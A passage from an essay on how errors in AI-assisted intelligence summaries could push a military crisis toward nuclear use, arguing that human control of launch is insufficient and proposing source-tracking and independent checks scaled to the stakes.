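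The false claim about the cargo would have played no direct part in the president's decision. By then the war and the movement of launchers would have been real. Even a perfect check of the nuclear warning data would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in a document that other officers had acted on days or weeks before. Human control of the launch still matters, because a president can refuse to fire, as several people in the Cold War alarms refused to believe a machine, while an automatic system might not refuse. But the pledge covers only the last decision and does nothing to keep a crisis from reaching that point.

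Checks at the earlier stage would have to track where a claim came from. A report could state which conclusions came from an AI system and include the original evidence, such as the manifest entry, beside the interpretation. Before forces move, someone who had not seen the AI's answer could interpret the same evidence. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional rule of checking information against several sources. That rule works only if the sources reach the reader without passing through the same chatbot.

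Such checks take time, and the military adopted AI partly to save time. Requiring a second interpretation of every AI-assisted summary would lose most of the time saved and tempt analysts to leave out that they had used AI. A more realistic rule would require more checking when an error could do more harm. An office planning next month's fuel deliveries can tolerate an occasional error, but a commander about to board another nuclear power's ship would need to have someone read the manifest before the aircraft take off.
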